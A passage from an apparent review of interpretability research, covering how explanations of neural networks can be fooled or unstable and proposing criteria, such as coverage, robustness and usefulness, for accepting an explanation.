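The explanations can also be fragile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an altered picture can fool a classifier while the map meant to explain its answer still looks normal. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that small rewordings can change the main features researchers read from a language model. They also calculated formal limits on how far the simplified networks used to find those features can depart from the model.

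Researchers still have no agreed standard for accepting an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five points: whether the importance assigned to each component matches its measured effect, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the result holds under a new random seed or a paraphrase, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation to predict or repair the model. A working attack is evidence mainly on the last point. It is weak evidence of coverage, because an explanation that accounts for a small part of what the model does can still produce one successful prediction.

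The review also recommends stating exactly what researchers examined. Others can check the claim "We found no such circuit among the most influential tenth of the connections", but not "no such circuit exists". According to the review, even an explanation that passes every test is only the best one the current evidence supports. Its example is small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published a detailed account of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete.
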